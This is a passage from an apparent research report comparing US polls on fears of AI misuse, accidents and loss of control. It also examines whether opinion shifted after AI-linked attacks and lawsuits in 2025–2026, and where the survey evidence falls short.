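Pollsters have asked about each of these dangers, but apparently not in one survey with matching questions. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* describes an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults that included a question about a form of misuse. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) describes a poll about accidents commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that covered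 loss of control. The table is based on the published summaries, which may shorten the original questions.

| Danger | Date | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | August 2025 | AI's role in "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals" | 77% worried |
| Accident | August 2023 | Whether AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | 83% believe it could |
| Loss of control | June 2026 | Whether the risk is serious and Congress should ensure that it is addressed | 84% agree |

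The similar percentages do not show that Americans fear the three dangers equally. People can believe that an accident could happen without worrying about it. The statement about loss of control combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Futurism reports that 67 per cent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll also expected AI to have consequences beyond our control, but those consequences could include lost jobs as well as rogue machines.

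People who describe their fears in their own words mention both bad actors and uncontrollable AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears of 330 Americans. Lost jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use, for example by countries or businesses, 66 times, and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. GZERO Media (2026) describes a June poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which misuse and loss of control were among the most common fears.

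When surveys list specific dangers, those that involve people misusing AI tend to rank high. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried Americans most out of 16 issues in October 2025. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2023 international survey in which cybersecurity ranked above system failure. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked Americans which groups they were "most worried about using AI to manipulate people", and criminals, terrorists and foreign governments ranked above domestic politicians. That question assumes misuse, so the answers show which attackers people fear, but not whether they fear attackers more than faulty AI.

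People who fear attackers may still want to hold others responsible too. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and no regulation, which would leave only users responsible for illegal activity. Some 78 per cent chose the standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. But the standards would also have guarded against AI evading human control, so voters could have chosen them without thinking that a company shares the blame for its users' crimes. The Canadian polls on reporting users to the police have a similar limit, because people can want companies to prevent attacks without blaming them for past ones.

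Using American data from 2023, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to favour slowing its development or banning some systems. An attack that made AI seem riskier might therefore increase support for such restrictions, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that it would.

### Opinion before and after attacks

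Several polls asked the same questions before and after known attacks, and most show Americans becoming more negative about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that views of AI worsened between April 2025 and March 2026, although more people were using it. The Tumbler Ridge attack and the disclosure of the Claude espionage campaign both happened in that period. Gallup's survey on AI found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent between 2025 and 2026.

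Neither change can be attributed to an attack, because worry about jobs was growing at the same time. In the same Gallup research, the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent. The trend also began before most of the attacks. Research!America asked about AI four times between August 2023 and January 2026 and found that growing numbers of men and women, with and without degrees, saw it as a risk.

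The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the best of these series for detecting change. It interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Across the full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same months, so opinions about AI can change quickly.

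The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened a week before the first round of interviews, so the survey has no data from before it. The survey spans the start of Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI in April and the state's lawsuit in June. Neither had a visible effect, at least on answers to this general question.

No study seems to have told some people about an AI-assisted attack and others about an AI accident with the same damage, then questioned both groups again months later. Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the crime but questioned participants only once. Annenberg surveyed the same people again but did not ask about misuse or accidents. It is therefore unknown whether blaming developers and AI for an accident leads to lasting fear. Such a study looks feasible, since 93 per cent of Annenberg's first-round respondents also answered the second round.
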